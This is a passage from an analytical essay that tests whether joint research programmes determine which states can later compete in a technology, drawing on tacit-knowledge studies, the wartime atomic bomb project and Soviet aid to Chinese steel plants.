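# Does joint research on transformative technologies decide which nations can compete later?

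## The claim, its terms and what would refute it

Governments often develop costly or uncertain technology together. British scientists worked on the American atomic bomb, and seven partners, including China, the European Union and the United States, are building the ITER fusion reactor in France. In a *joint research programme*, two or more states, or firms and laboratories from them, do research or development together under an agreement. The partners may later become rivals. The *later competition* is the stage at which former partners, or outsiders, pursue the technology separately for military, commercial or political advantage.

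Some people claim that joint research on a transformative technology determines which states can compete later, because taking part gives a state institutional knowledge it could not compete without. If they are right, a government that stays out of a joint programme, or whose rivals keep it out, loses the ability to compete later as well as a share of the results. The same would apply to a joint programme in artificial intelligence.

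Set out as an argument, the claim has four premises:

1. **Transfer.** Joint research gives participants knowledge that outsiders do not get.
2. **Retention.** Participants keep that knowledge and can use it after the cooperation ends.
3. **Necessity.** Outsiders cannot get the knowledge by a *substitute route* (hiring, espionage, purchase, reverse engineering, publications or independent work) in time to compete.
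4. **Causation.** Participation itself, and not whatever made the state a participant, explains its later success.

All four have to hold. A programme can teach its members a great deal without being a prerequisite for competing later, if other people learned the same things elsewhere. Evidence that engineers came home knowing more supports the claim that the programme transferred knowledge, but not that it was necessary.

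### Knowledge that documents do not carry

*Codified knowledge* is recorded in papers, drawings, code or data, so outsiders can get it from a copy. *Tacit knowledge* is skill and judgement that people gain by doing and that documents do not fully convey. The case for the claim rests largely on tacit knowledge, and the standard example is a small, fairly cheap laser.

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory, which *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) calls "Origin", announced a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got much above half an atmosphere, because at higher pressures the electrical discharge that energises the gas tends to break down into an arc. Origin's TEA laser (transversely excited, atmospheric pressure) avoided the arc by firing very short pulses across the laser's axis. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could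 build another in a few days.

In the summer of 1971, the sociologist Collins interviewed people at seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had got one working from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had all been in contact with a laboratory whose laser already worked, through visits, telephone calls or people who moved between the two. Of the twelve transfers of know-how that Collins traced, four involved a longer stay, such as a fellowship or a student placement. Contact often failed the first time, and the learners went back for more visits. Respondents described two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed. Another British group made what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

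Contact was so important because the experts did not know which details mattered, so they could not write them down. For example, the source laboratory supplied equations for the electrodes' curved profile and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. One laboratory could not machine them that exactly. Another filed them roughly to shape from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of those lasers worked.

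Rivalry further limited what laboratories shared. Nobody reported being refused a visit, but some hosts answered questions and volunteered nothing. One told Collins that he had always spoken the truth, "but not the whole truth". The British laboratory that helped the others most freely was a defence establishment well ahead of them, and Collins thought it was generous because it had the least to fear. Partners who expect to compete later have more to fear from sharing.

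This strongly supports the transfer premise, or at least the idea behind it, that know-how travels with people. But it is closer to a counterexample to the necessity premise. Most of the British scientists first heard of the laser from a short note in *New Scientist*. They came to it as outsiders, and those who succeeded found a substitute route by visiting or hiring people who knew how to build one. One British laboratory failed to build a laser and bought one instead. Collins also records that a British and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind Origin on a more advanced version, and he accepts that someone could reinvent the device without reading anything about it. He also says he chose a field unusually well suited to his point, because it was new and experimental and most of the skill was visible in the apparatus.

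A harder skill can delay outsiders for much longer. For about 20 years a group at Moscow State University reported that sapphire had a very high quality factor, a measure of how slowly a struck object stops ringing. The group measured up to 400 million. Nobody elsewhere got past about 50 million until 1999, and some Western scientists doubted the Russian figure. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) follows a Glasgow team that spent a week in Moscow in 1998 and then twice hosted a Moscow physicist in its laboratory for a week. On his second visit they measured more than 100 million. They had learned to hang the crystal on a much shorter thread, to accept a cruder vacuum on trial runs, and to grease fine silk by drawing it behind an ear. Mostly they had learned patience from the physicist, who would vary tiny details for days before he believed a low result. A member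 of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present, a small example of the retention premise. But in July 1999, within weeks of the Glasgow success, an Australian group mentioned its own independent replication.

From this case Collins sorted what personal contact can pass on into five kinds:

- *Concealed* knowledge is what the expert keeps back, or what a journal has no room for.
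- *Mismatched salience* means that the two sides attend to different variables, so that the learner does not know what to ask and the expert does not know what to mention.
- *Ostensive* knowledge has to be pointed at or felt, like the right amount of grease.
- *Unrecognised* knowledge is a habit whose importance the expert has never noticed.
- *Uncognised* knowledge resembles a native speaker's grammar, which people use without knowing how.

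An agreement to exchange reports is a much weaker form of joint research than a shared laboratory, whatever the treaty calls it. Even a partner that promises to disclose everything it has been concealing will leave out habits it has never noticed, and the other side can learn those only by working in the same room.

Tacit knowledge does not always stay tacit. Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives the example of PCR, the standard method of copying DNA, which at first depended on one technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory but is now done with a machine that laboratories can buy. Cowan, David and Foray (2000), in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, offered a sceptic's guide to how their fellow economists had been using the notion. The value of having taken part in joint research may therefore shrink with time,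 as instruments and manuals take over work that only trained people could do before.

### From skilled people to institutions

States compete through organisations, and a few returning scientists are not yet an organisation. *Institutional knowledge* is the codified and tacit knowledge that a country's laboratories, firms and agencies hold as working teams, so that it outlasts any one person. The difference shows up even inside one country. When the United States set up a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers had access to all the explicit knowledge of the first, Los Alamos. As Dennis tells it, their first two tests failed, and one explosion was too feeble to knock down the tower that held the device. (They were also attempting new designs with new materials, so lack of experience was only part of the trouble.)

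In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie describes the judgement of American bomb designers as communal and hierarchical. Individuals make proposals, and senior colleagues who have been through many tests review them. The designers had a motive to stress judgement because it gave them an argument against a test ban, but MacKenzie notes that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement. Collins later went further and argued that the group itself holds one form of tacit knowledge. Taber (2013), in a review of Collins's book, summarises this view as individuals drawing on knowledge that society holds.

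If know-how lives in a team, it can vanish when the team breaks up, even if every member is alive and remembers their own part. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, a 2023 article on how to make disarmament last, lists the erosion of tacit knowledge as one way a weapons complex breaks down. A state that sends forty scientists to a joint programme but has no laboratory for them to return to may well satisfy the transfer premise and fail on retention.

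### Absorptive capacity

Some organisations learn far more than others from the same exposure. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, explained this by what the organisation already knows. They were writing about firms, and they defined absorptive capacity as the ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. For states the definition carries over with "commercial" struck out: absorptive capacity is the prior expertise an organisation needs in order to recognise, take in and use knowledge from outside. Their model of where a firm's technical knowledge comes from amounts to this:

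*knowledge gained = own research + a × (rivals' findings that leak out + knowledge from outside the industry)*

The fraction *a* is absorptive capacity, which rises with the firm's own research. It is high for every firm in an easy field, but in a difficult field it is close to zero for a firm that does no research of its own. The bracket then adds almost nothing, however much others publish.

Cohen and Levinthal drew from this a possibility they called lockout. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back in, because it no longer recognizes the signs that the field has become worth entering, and even if it does, catching up now costs more than keeping up would have. It can't easily solve this by hiring experts, because new staff need time to learn how the firm works before their expertise is useful. This is the best theoretical support for the necessity premise,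 because if a state builds its first expertise through joint research, missing that research could shut it out permanently.

The evidence is narrower than the theory. Using data on 1,719 business units in American manufacturing, Cohen and Levinthal found that firms generally spent more on research where outside knowledge was harder to absorb. Firms spent a larger share of their sales revenue on research in industries where basic science, which nobody tailors to a firm's needs, was more relevant, but not in those where applied science was. So firms behave as if absorptive capacity matters. But the data are a snapshot of spending in the mid-1970s and do not follow any firm that left a field and tried to return, so lockout remains an inference. Lockout may also be weaker among states, which can fund laboratories and universities for decades without making a profit.

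Cohen and Levinthal's work on absorptive capacity also weakens the claim. They warned firms in quickly advancing fields that to benefit from a cooperative venture, they must not only join it but also invest in their own ability to use its findings. The causation premise has a more serious problem, which is that prior expertise could produce both the invitation and the later success. Partners tend to invite states that already have good laboratories, and those states are the most likely to compete later whether or not anybody invites them.

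### Joint research and its substitutes

In joint research, each side does some of the work. With aid, one side hands over what it already knows; with a purchase, the recipient pays for it; and with espionage, the recipient takes it without permission. Dennis discusses an example of each from the history of nuclear weapons. Britain worked alongside the Americans; the Soviet Union had documents from a spy; Pakistan reportedly received blueprints and enriched uranium from China; and Libya tried to buy a complete production system from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In Dennis's judgement, the Chinese aid did little to speed up the Pakistani bomb, because the Pakistanis still had to learn how to build one, and it is unclear who in Libya could have used the equipment.

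These examples suggest that joint work may pass on more than a gift or a theft does, but they do not justify counting gifts and thefts as joint work. Aid, purchase and espionage have to count as substitutes for it. A state that took no part in a programme might steal the drawings and succeed after some years of work. If a defender of the claim called that state a participant because its knowledge came from the programme, every outsider who succeeded would be a participant by definition, and no evidence could count against the claim that joint work is necessary. Real cases are often mixed, and then it makes sense to ask what the state learned from each source.

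### How strong a prerequisite?

"Prerequisite" can mean several things, which invented numbers help to distinguish. Suppose a participant needs 5 years after the joint programme ends to build the technology for itself, while an outsider needs 12, even by the best substitute route open to it. Entry matters only within the first 8 years, because after that the market has settled or the military advantage has gone. The participant enters 3 years before that deadline and the outsider 4 years after it. Taking part was a *practical prerequisite*, because missing the programme delayed the outsider until entry no longer mattered.

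If entry instead counts for 15 years, the outsider arrives with 3 years to spare, even though neither state's speed has changed and the 7-year gap between them remains. Taking part is then only a *head start*, because it saves time or money but outsiders can still arrive in time. It would be a *strict prerequisite* only if outsiders failed no matter how long they had.

Learning from others is unlikely to be a strict prerequisite for building a technology, because the first team to build it had nobody to learn from. Dennis points out that the designers of the first atomic bomb had no tacit knowledge of building one and acquired it on the job. Everyone since has had the advantage of knowing that a bomb is possible. A defender of the strict version can fairly reply that the first team sometimes succeeded only because several states pooled their resources, but this concerns money and materials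 more than knowledge.

Dennis concludes that tacit knowledge of the bomb gives a head start. Lacking it, he writes, is a "show slower" rather than a "show stopper". *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes a case that shows how small the delay can be. Iranian engineers had what they needed to make centrifuges for enriching uranium, but many of the machines destroyed themselves because technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat that unbalanced the spinning rotors. A visitor from a working plant might have told them to wear gloves. Instead they found out by trial and error, losing a number of centrifuges and, Carrigan estimates, probably some weeks of work. A programme has to overcome many such obstacles, so these delays accumulate.

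The outsider's 12 years could be shortened. If it can hire a few of the participants' engineers and get down to 7, it arrives inside the 8-year window, and joining the research is a head start rather than a practical prerequisite. One must also fix the window on independent grounds, before looking to see who arrived. If the window closes on the day the last participant got in, the finding that no outsider made it will reflect the choice of date and won't support the claim.

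### The two-by-two test

Every state falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it took part in the joint programme and whether it competed later.

| | Competed later | Did not compete later |
|---|---|---|
| **Took part** | Fits the claim, but fits rival explanations too | Refutes sufficiency |
| **Did not take part** | Refutes necessity | Fits the claim, provided the state tried to compete |

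A single state that competed without joining the research shows that taking part was not a strict prerequisite for that technology. If the state arrived while entry still counted, taking part was not a practical prerequisite either. A participant that never competed shows that taking part is not enough. The claim doesn't say it is, but people who urge a government to join a programme so that it can compete later often assume so. Such a case is evidence about transfer and retention only if the state wanted to compete and could not, and many participants choose not to compete. Outsiders that never competed are also weak evidence for the claim, because most of them never tried.

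The usual evidence is a list of countries that took part in joint research and could later compete. Such a list can't show that taking part was necessary, because it leaves out any countries that succeeded without it, or that it was sufficient, because it leaves out any that took part and failed. Carrigan's article, for example, reports that in almost every successful nuclear state, from Britain, France and China to India and Pakistan, some scientists trained abroad in the early years. She wants to persuade governments to watch who comes to study, and the pattern may be reason enough for that. Showing that the training was necessary would also require a search for states that succeeded without it, and showing that it was sufficient would require a search for states that sent students to the same laboratories and failed.

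Even a full table does not settle causation, because participants may already have been better placed to compete before they joined. In another invented example, 10 of 12 participants later compete (83 per cent), against 2 of 40 outsiders (5 per cent). All the participants had strong laboratories before they joined, but only 3 of the outsiders did, including the 2 that competed. Among states with strong laboratories, the comparison is therefore 10 of 12 against 2 of 3, and most of the apparent effect of taking part disappears. With so few cases, the remaining difference could easily be chance. The most useful outsiders to study are therefore those that had the laboratories, the money and the wish to compete, but stayed out for an unrelated reason, such as a partner's veto.

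## The wartime atomic bomb project: what Britain, Canada and France took away

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, is the best-known case of joint research that gave way to separate national efforts. British scientists worked at its bomb laboratory, Los Alamos in New Mexico. The United States then excluded them, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. Canada and a few French scientists also took part in the project. The Soviet Union was not part of it but tested a bomb in 1949, three years before Britain.

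### Why Britain wanted a merger

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at Birmingham University, calculated that a bomb would need far less uranium than anyone had thought. The MAUD Committee, a group of senior scientists, studied the question for the next year and reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Churchill approved the work within weeks, making Britain the first state to decide to acquire an atomic bomb, as Brown notes in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*.

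In October 1941 Roosevelt suggested to Churchill that the United States and Britain coordinate their atomic work or even conduct it jointly. Churchill replied coolly two months later. Lee (2022), in *Crucial?*, a study of the British contribution, counts this response among Churchill's graver errors in handling the alliance. The British thought they were ahead, and they did not want to depend on anyone. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had warned him that whoever owned a uranium enrichment plant could dictate terms to the rest of the world. Cherwell did not want to be at the mercy of even a trusted neighbour.

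But Britain could not build such a plant in wartime. A year after the MAUD report, it lacked the steel and skilled men for a pilot version, and the Americans had overtaken it. In mid-1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, told Churchill that the pioneering British research was "a dwindling asset" and that "unless we capitalise it quickly . . . we shall be outstripped". In Anderson's view, Britain could hope to join the American project because of what its scientists already knew, but that knowledge was becoming less useful to the Americans every month.

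His written proposals reached Washington in August 1942, after the US Army had taken over the project. According to *The British Mission*, a short history by the British defence official Fakley, the Americans probably no longer thought Britain had anything useful to offer. They put off the question of a merger and limited the exchange of information to a few topics. In a February 1943 telegram, later published by the State Department, Churchill complained to Roosevelt's assistant Harry Hopkins that the War Department wanted news of British experiments "while refusing altogether any information about theirs".

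British officials concluded that a wholly independent programme would come too late to affect the war in Europe. Lee traces Churchill's renewed pressure for a deal to fears that Germany might finish first if the Allies worked apart, and to concern about what would become of Britain after the war without nuclear know-how. So at least some people in the British government believed something close to the claim this report examines, and they made large concessions because of it.

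### Who could learn what

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) on 19 August. They said the work would go faster if the two countries pooled "all available British and American brains and resources", and that building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste resources. The countries agreed not to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or tell anyone else about the work without the other's consent. Britain also gave up any claim to industrial and commercial benefits after the war beyond what the American president considered fair.

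*Canadian Contributions to the Manhattan Project and Early Nuclear Research* (Andrews, Andrews and Mason, 2021) describes full cooperation under the agreement in scientific research but, in more applied fields, only as much communication as would finish the project quickly. A partner could therefore expect to learn the physics, but to learn the manufacturing only where its help would speed up the work.

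Fakley counts 19 members of the British Mission at Los Alamos and about 35 at Berkeley in California, where they worked on separating uranium. The technical staff at Los Alamos grew to around 3,000, so the Mission made up less than one per cent of it. But its members joined existing groups, and six of them became heads of joint groups. William Penney, an expert on blast waves, belonged to the inner circle of five that helped to steer the whole programme. They saw far more of the work this way than a delegation exchanging reports would have.

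There was one important exception. The Americans kept the British out of the groups that prepared plutonium and studied its chemistry and metallurgy.

The Mission probably did not change the outcome. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, praised the British contribution but said the United States could have managed without it. Lee agrees that the Americans would have had their bomb either way. The bargain was lopsided in Britain's favour, at least in terms of knowledge.

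The wartime collaboration did not last. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in a private memorandum that full collaboration, military and commercial, should continue after the defeat of Japan unless both sides ended it. Brown reports that Roosevelt told nobody in his government, and the promise was not kept. In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after the senator who introduced it. Anyone who passed on "restricted data", which included civilian information, now risked the death penalty. At Los Alamos the remaining British scientists lost access even to reports they had written themselves, as Piccolo (2023) records in *Los Alamos and the British Mission*. The last of them left in April 1947. A looser arrangement in 1948 allowed some technical information to be shared, but officials in Washington argued over how much, and the exposure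 of a spy in the British programme in 1950 ended any remaining prospect of a joint effort.

### What Britain remembered and what it worked out again

A small group of British ministers decided in January 1947 to build a bomb. The Americans had seen it coming. They knew that Britain could draw on the scientists now going home, according to *What's the Context?* (2022), an account by the British government's own historians, and this made Britain the likeliest country to get the bomb next. (It was not next, as things turned out.)

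The McMahon Act had created something like an experiment on the retention premise, because the written records stayed in New Mexico while the people came back. Penney, who now ran the weapons work, had his team try to copy the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. The Los Alamos veterans helped to compile "a working manual" from memory, which they hoped would spare them from repeating the American work. The most useful contributor was Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist with an outstanding memory of Los Alamos. He had also been memorising the work for the Soviet Union, and unlike his colleagues he had taken papers away with him. MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi describe this in a chapter of *Knowing Machines*.

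The manual helped less than they had hoped. The veterans could list the components and explain the principle, but they often did not know how to make the components. The nineteen of them had not worked on everything, and their knowledge of plutonium metallurgy, one of the subjects from which the Americans had excluded them, was "sketchy". They also had to repeat experiments because the numerical results were in American files. In 1944 planners had imagined a post-war establishment of fewer than 400 people for reactors and weapons together. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on the weapon alone. Penney changed the design in 1950 on safety grounds and his staff changed it again the next year, so the team did not produce a copy of the American bomb.

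The whole British effort took five years, compared with about three for the American one. The difference was due to a shortage of skilled staff, whom other parts of the British state would not release, and a much smaller budget for making plutonium, rather than a lack of know-how.

Gowing (1974), in *Canada's Plutonium Contribution to Britain's Nuclear Weapons Programme*, a set of extracts from her official history, describes the three men on whom the programme depended. Penney came from Los Alamos. John Cockcroft, who ran the new research establishment at Harwell, had directed the joint British-Canadian laboratory in Montreal. The third, the engineer Christopher Hinton, knew nothing about atomic energy when the government asked him at the end of 1945 to design and build the factories. His first plutonium, not yet pure enough for a bomb, arrived on 31 March 1952, the date he had promised.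 Evidently, someone could run the largest industrial part of the programme without having worked on the wartime project.

Hinton relied heavily on people who had taken part in the wartime project. His separation plant, the most complicated of the factories, used chemistry from the Montreal laboratory. The Americans had not shared their own separation methods with Montreal, so its chemists, under the Frenchman Bertrand Goldschmidt, had started on a different method that they thought was more promising. At the end of 1946 the British authorities asked a team of twelve chemists and chemical engineers in Canada, led by Robert Spence, to turn this into an industrial process by the following September. The team finished on time, working with 20 milligrams of plutonium extracted from four rods taken from an American reactor. In the summer of 1949 a pilot plant in Canada gave the first real confirmation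 that the process worked. Metallurgists at Harwell used plutonium from Canada to make their first metal in December 1951, some months before Hinton's factory produced any.

The partnership here gave Britain a team that had spent the war working on the problem with a little American material and no American instructions. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's claim that firms in cooperative ventures gain in proportion to the research they do themselves. It also means that a partner's secrecy can be less damaging than it looks, provided the excluded side has its own laboratory.

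Britain had difficulty bringing its scientists home. When a recruiting board from the British Civil Service visited Montreal at the end of 1945, the scientists were hostile because their experiences had left them deeply suspicious of government employment. They changed their minds when they heard that Cockcroft would direct Harwell. Gowing judged that nobody else, except perhaps James Chadwick, who had led the British Mission, could have attracted the scientists Harwell needed from North America. The retention premise held for Britain, but for a while it depended on Cockcroft's appointment.

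Fakley writes that the British programme would have gone very differently without the wartime collaboration. When Britain and the United States resumed cooperation in 1958 and compared what they had done in the meantime, they found their weapons technology "remarkably similar". Fakley was a senior scientist in the Ministry of Defence and so not a neutral source, but Gowing's details support his claim that the programme owed much to the wartime work. Neither can say how long Britain would have taken without it. The similarity may also show how far a competent country can get in eleven years mostly on its own.

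### Canada and France

In August 1942 British officials asked C. J. Mackenzie, the president of Canada's National Research Council, to host a nuclear laboratory because their scientific team included too many foreigners for the Americans to accept it on US soil. Mackenzie agreed partly to help the war effort and partly to get in "on the ground floor of a great technological process".

The Montreal laboratory nearly collapsed within months. In December 1942 the Americans stopped almost all cooperation outside isotope separation, and the Montreal scientists could do only small experiments with the one stock of heavy water they had brought from Europe. Heavy water slows neutrons down, so that a reactor can run on natural uranium. The Quebec Agreement rescued the laboratory, and in 1944 Groves and Chadwick agreed that Canada should have a heavy-water reactor, although everyone knew it would be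 finished too late to help with the bomb. A small test reactor at Chalk River started up on 5 September 1945, the first to run outside the United States. When Cockcroft left for Harwell, W. B. Lewis took over the laboratory and held senior posts there until 1973.

Canada never built a bomb, so in the two-by-two test of bomb programmes it belongs with the participants that did not compete. It is weak evidence there because it did not try to build one, although it had reactors, uranium mines and, from 1949, its own plutonium. Canada did compete in power reactors. It runs a large fleet of its own design, which Andrews and colleagues trace back to the wartime partnership.

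Some accounts begin the story of Canadian nuclear research well before the joint wartime project, with Ernest Rutherford's work on radioactivity in Montreal around 1900 and an experiment that George Laurence set up in an Ottawa basement in 1940. The joint project may therefore not fully explain Canada's later ability to compete. But I would not give Laurence's experiment much weight, because it was small, using half a ton of uranium oxide and ten tons of coke.

 

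The allies brought Canada its first full nuclear laboratory, its heavy water and most of its experienced reactor scientists. Many of the scientists later went home, but the laboratory stayed. Canada's gains seem to owe more to taking part in the joint research than Britain's do, because Canada had less to begin with.

France is harder to classify. Before the war, a group at the Collège de France in Paris led heavy-water research. When Germany invaded, two of its members, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, escaped to England with almost the entire world supply of heavy water, and both later worked in Canada. The French state took no part in this work, and under the Quebec Agreement the partners could not inform it without each other's consent. But individual French scientists learned what they could. Goldschmidt had worked on plutonium in Chicago before he went to Montreal. He had never handed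 in his Chicago badge, and when he went back to visit, his friends there let him take a few micrograms of plutonium.

These men knew about reactors and materials, but none had worked on weapon design. France committed itself to a bomb only in 1954, after years of political opposition and a widespread feeling that only a superpower could build one. The British test had weakened that feeling. Two research centres opened in 1955, and the staff passed 750 in 1957 and tripled over the next two years. The first French test succeeded in February 1960. MacKenzie and Spinardi found no sign that the French copied anyone's design.

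Their dates for the four programmes allow a rough comparison:

| | Part in the wartime project | Contact with an earlier design team | Began | First test | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Led it | None existed | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | None, apart from spies | No | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | Partner | Yes | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | A few scientists, none on design | No | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |

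Of the three later programmes, only Britain's had veterans of an earlier design team, and it was no faster than the others. Counting from late 1945, when Britain began planning to make plutonium, it was slower. MacKenzie and Spinardi warn against reading the durations as a measure of difficulty, since they depend on urgency and money and combine the time spent designing the weapon with the time spent producing its material. Britain's experience may have saved it years that it then lost for lack of money. But the table does not support the view that taking part in the work at Los Alamos decided which countries could later build a bomb.

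### The outsider that came second

The Soviet Union had strong nuclear physicists and a small wartime project. No Soviet scientist worked on the Manhattan Project, and nobody from the Manhattan Project joined the Soviet effort. But Fuchs passed Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American bomb in June 1945. Dennis points out that Britain started from the same source as the Soviet Union, but had Fuchs himself to work with rather than just his documents.

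Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, and a few trusted colleagues received the papers in the second half of 1945. They were already working on their own design but thought it safer to copy one that had worked. When Khariton asked for 70 people to staff the first weapons laboratory, his superiors asked why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number. He later maintained that Fuchs's information had not much reduced the experimental work, because his scientists had to do "all the same calculations and experiments". Their worst problems were in production, where they were amateurs, and in 1948 an experienced mechanical engineer became Khariton's deputy and took charge of it.

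Khariton had an obvious motive for playing down Fuchs's role. Brown thinks that Fuchs's treachery largely explains the 1949 test. MacKenzie and Spinardi take a position between the two, arguing that the stolen papers and the official American history published in 1945 gave the Soviet team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once, which is a large saving when each approach needs its own industry.

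Who is right hardly matters to the premise that taking part was necessary. If Fuchs's papers were worth a great deal, espionage was a good substitute for taking part, and if they were worth little, Soviet scientists substituted for it by doing most of the work independently. Either way, a state outside the programme got the bomb four years after the Americans, while it still mattered enormously, so taking part was neither strictly nor practically necessary.

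The Soviet route existed only because of the joint programme, as a defender of the claim might point out, since Fuchs went to Los Alamos as a member of the British Mission. This gives governments reason to worry about whom they admit to joint research, but it weakens the premise, because knowledge can leak in more ways when a programme trains more people.

A better objection is that the Soviet Union was exceptional. Stalin gave the bomb the highest priority and had a continental economy, and few outsiders were in the same position. France is a partial counterexample, as is China, which tested a bomb in 1964 without anyone from an earlier design team.

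### How much did experience matter?

MacKenzie and Spinardi make the most developed argument that tacit knowledge mattered a lot. They asked whether nuclear weapons could ever be "uninvented". They argue that if weapons design depends on tacit knowledge and nobody practises it for about two generations, the skill will die out, and anyone who then wants a bomb will have to reinvent much of it, even if the written records survive.

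MacKenzie and Spinardi start with Los Alamos. In 1942 the basic physics was well understood, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought that about six people could deal with the theory. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 staff, including secretaries. Within three years the technical staff was about seventy times as large. Some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but most of the surprises were in engineering, where problems that had looked simple on paper took hundreds of people to solve. MacKenzie and Spinardi also use testimony from nearly fifty people from the weapons laboratories and the record of later programmes, which had to reinvent a good deal even when they were trying to copy.

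They acknowledge gaps in their evidence. Historians of the bomb had not asked their question, so it remains possible that Los Alamos in 1943 lacked ordinary written knowledge from metallurgy and engineering. The designers they interviewed had mostly worked on sophisticated weapons, and simpler ones may demand less judgement.

Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, looks like the clearest case, because it had the Los Alamos documents and existing stocks of material but few staff who had ever designed a weapon. The core was a group of about forty from Berkeley, half of them physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, and relations with Los Alamos were too poor for the two laboratories to work together much. After the two failures in the spring of 1953, Livermore's first hydrogen bomb test, in April 1954, gave less than a tenth of the expected yield. The laboratory's first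 success came in March 1955.

Livermore's failures were a poor record for people with a complete set of documents, even if they were trying new designs. But as far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, every foreign programme succeeded at its first test, most without help from experienced designers. They acknowledge that this counts against a strong version of their view. Livermore's failures probably had more to do with attempting something new without experience than with being cut off from those who had it.

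The Nth Country Experiment is evidence to the contrary. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) describes how, in 1964, American officials tried to find out how easily another country could design a bomb. Livermore hired three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, and gave them access only to unclassified sources. These were plentiful, thanks in part to Atoms for Peace, the American programme for spreading civil nuclear technology. When the three wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and weapons designers they never met calculated the result and sent it back. After three years of part-time work they submitted a design. One of the laboratory's designers eventually told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", about the size of the Hiroshima explosion.

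So three beginners using public sources could do on paper what British ministers had feared Britain could not do without American help. But the hidden experts gave the three reliable answers that a real outsider would have had to get from its own experiments, and nobody built the device. The Soviet and British teams had their worst difficulties later, in production, which is consistent with the conclusion in *Nautilus* that the real obstacle was the supply of plutonium or enriched uranium. Neither the veterans of Los Alamos nor the readers of Fuchs's papers could bring home the industry needed to make these materials.

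Iraq is an example of an outsider that failed. From the mid-1970s it ran a determined and very well-funded programme, searched the open literature thoroughly and bought much of its equipment from Western companies, but by 1991 it still had no bomb. Lack of expertise may not be the only reason, because an Israeli air raid in 1981 destroyed the reactor that may have been its intended source of plutonium. But inspectors who examined the programme after the Gulf War found a shortage of skilled people at every stage. Britain, France and the Soviet Union all had accomplished nuclear physicists before 1940, years before they could have learned anything from the Manhattan Project. Iraq had no comparable expertise, and its funding did not make up for the lack of it.

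## The Sino-Soviet alliance: what lasts after cooperation ends

Like Iraq in the 1970s, China in 1949 had a government that wanted modern industry and, before long, nuclear weapons, but few people who knew how to build either. The Soviet Union supplied machines and teachers for ten years, then recalled the teachers and stopped sending the machines in the summer of 1960. The American break with Britain in 1946 had been just as abrupt, but the Soviet one left hundreds of Chinese factories at different stages of completion. Comparing what each factory had received with how it did over the next forty years therefore tests the retention premise better than Britain's single bomb programme could.

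### Steel plants with and without teachers

Between 1952 and 1957 the two governments agreed on what were known as the 156 Projects, although the final number was 139. These were heavy industry complexes worth about 45 per cent of China's GDP in 1949, and their plants were to duplicate Soviet ones. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) follows the 304 steel plants among them from 1949 to 2000. Each plant was due to get Soviet machinery and blueprints, then about three years of training from Soviet experts. Engineers would take classes in mathematics, physics and chemistry, supervisors would learn planning and quality control, and technicians would learn to run the new machines.

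Almost all Soviet aid to China arrived late. Soviet factories could not keep up with the orders, and fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed equipment bound for China. The Soviet experts first had to learn to operate furnaces that were new even in the Soviet Union, and their interpreters needed longer than expected to learn Chinese. In the meantime, the plants ran on old Chinese equipment. When the Soviet Union withdrew its experts in July 1960, they took their documents home. By then, 98 plants had received both machines and training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received neither.

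Luck played a large part in how much each Chinese steel plant gained from Soviet help. The plants at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were all meant to copy the same blast-furnace works in Volgograd. The furnaces for Baotou and Tangshan left the Soviet Union in 1957, but a fire destroyed the one for Taiyuan. The training team reached Baotou in 1958 but had to go home before reaching Tangshan. Gardner Clark, a specialist on the two countries' steel industries who visited in the early 1960s, found Baotou making high-quality steel under systematic quality control. Tangshan had the same modern furnace, but its workers were copying Soviet designs "without thinking" and scrapping an enormous amount of their output. Taiyuan looked new from a distance but was full of equipment typical of the 1930s.

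Chinese planners had little room to steer the teachers towards the most promising plants, because the machines, the experts' skills and even the interpreters' vocabulary were specific to the Soviet factory that each plant was copying. Such steering would have made the comparison worthless. The three groups were also similar in the year before their transfers were due. Their average output differed by less than half of one per cent, and each had about 3,500 workers per plant, including 360 to 380 engineers. Their performance had not been diverging over the previous five years either. Giorcelli and Li found no sign that the government later favoured the trained plants with loans or extra materials. Leaving out Manchuria, where some plants stood on the sites of older Japanese works, hardly changed the results.

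There is reason to trust the production figures, even though managers in a planned economy have incentives to exaggerate. The figures come from the steel association's annual reports, which were for internal use. Other people in the industry checked them, and the state firms that received the steel could compare the reported tonnage with what arrived. The figures also agree with records in separate government archives of which plants adopted new technology.

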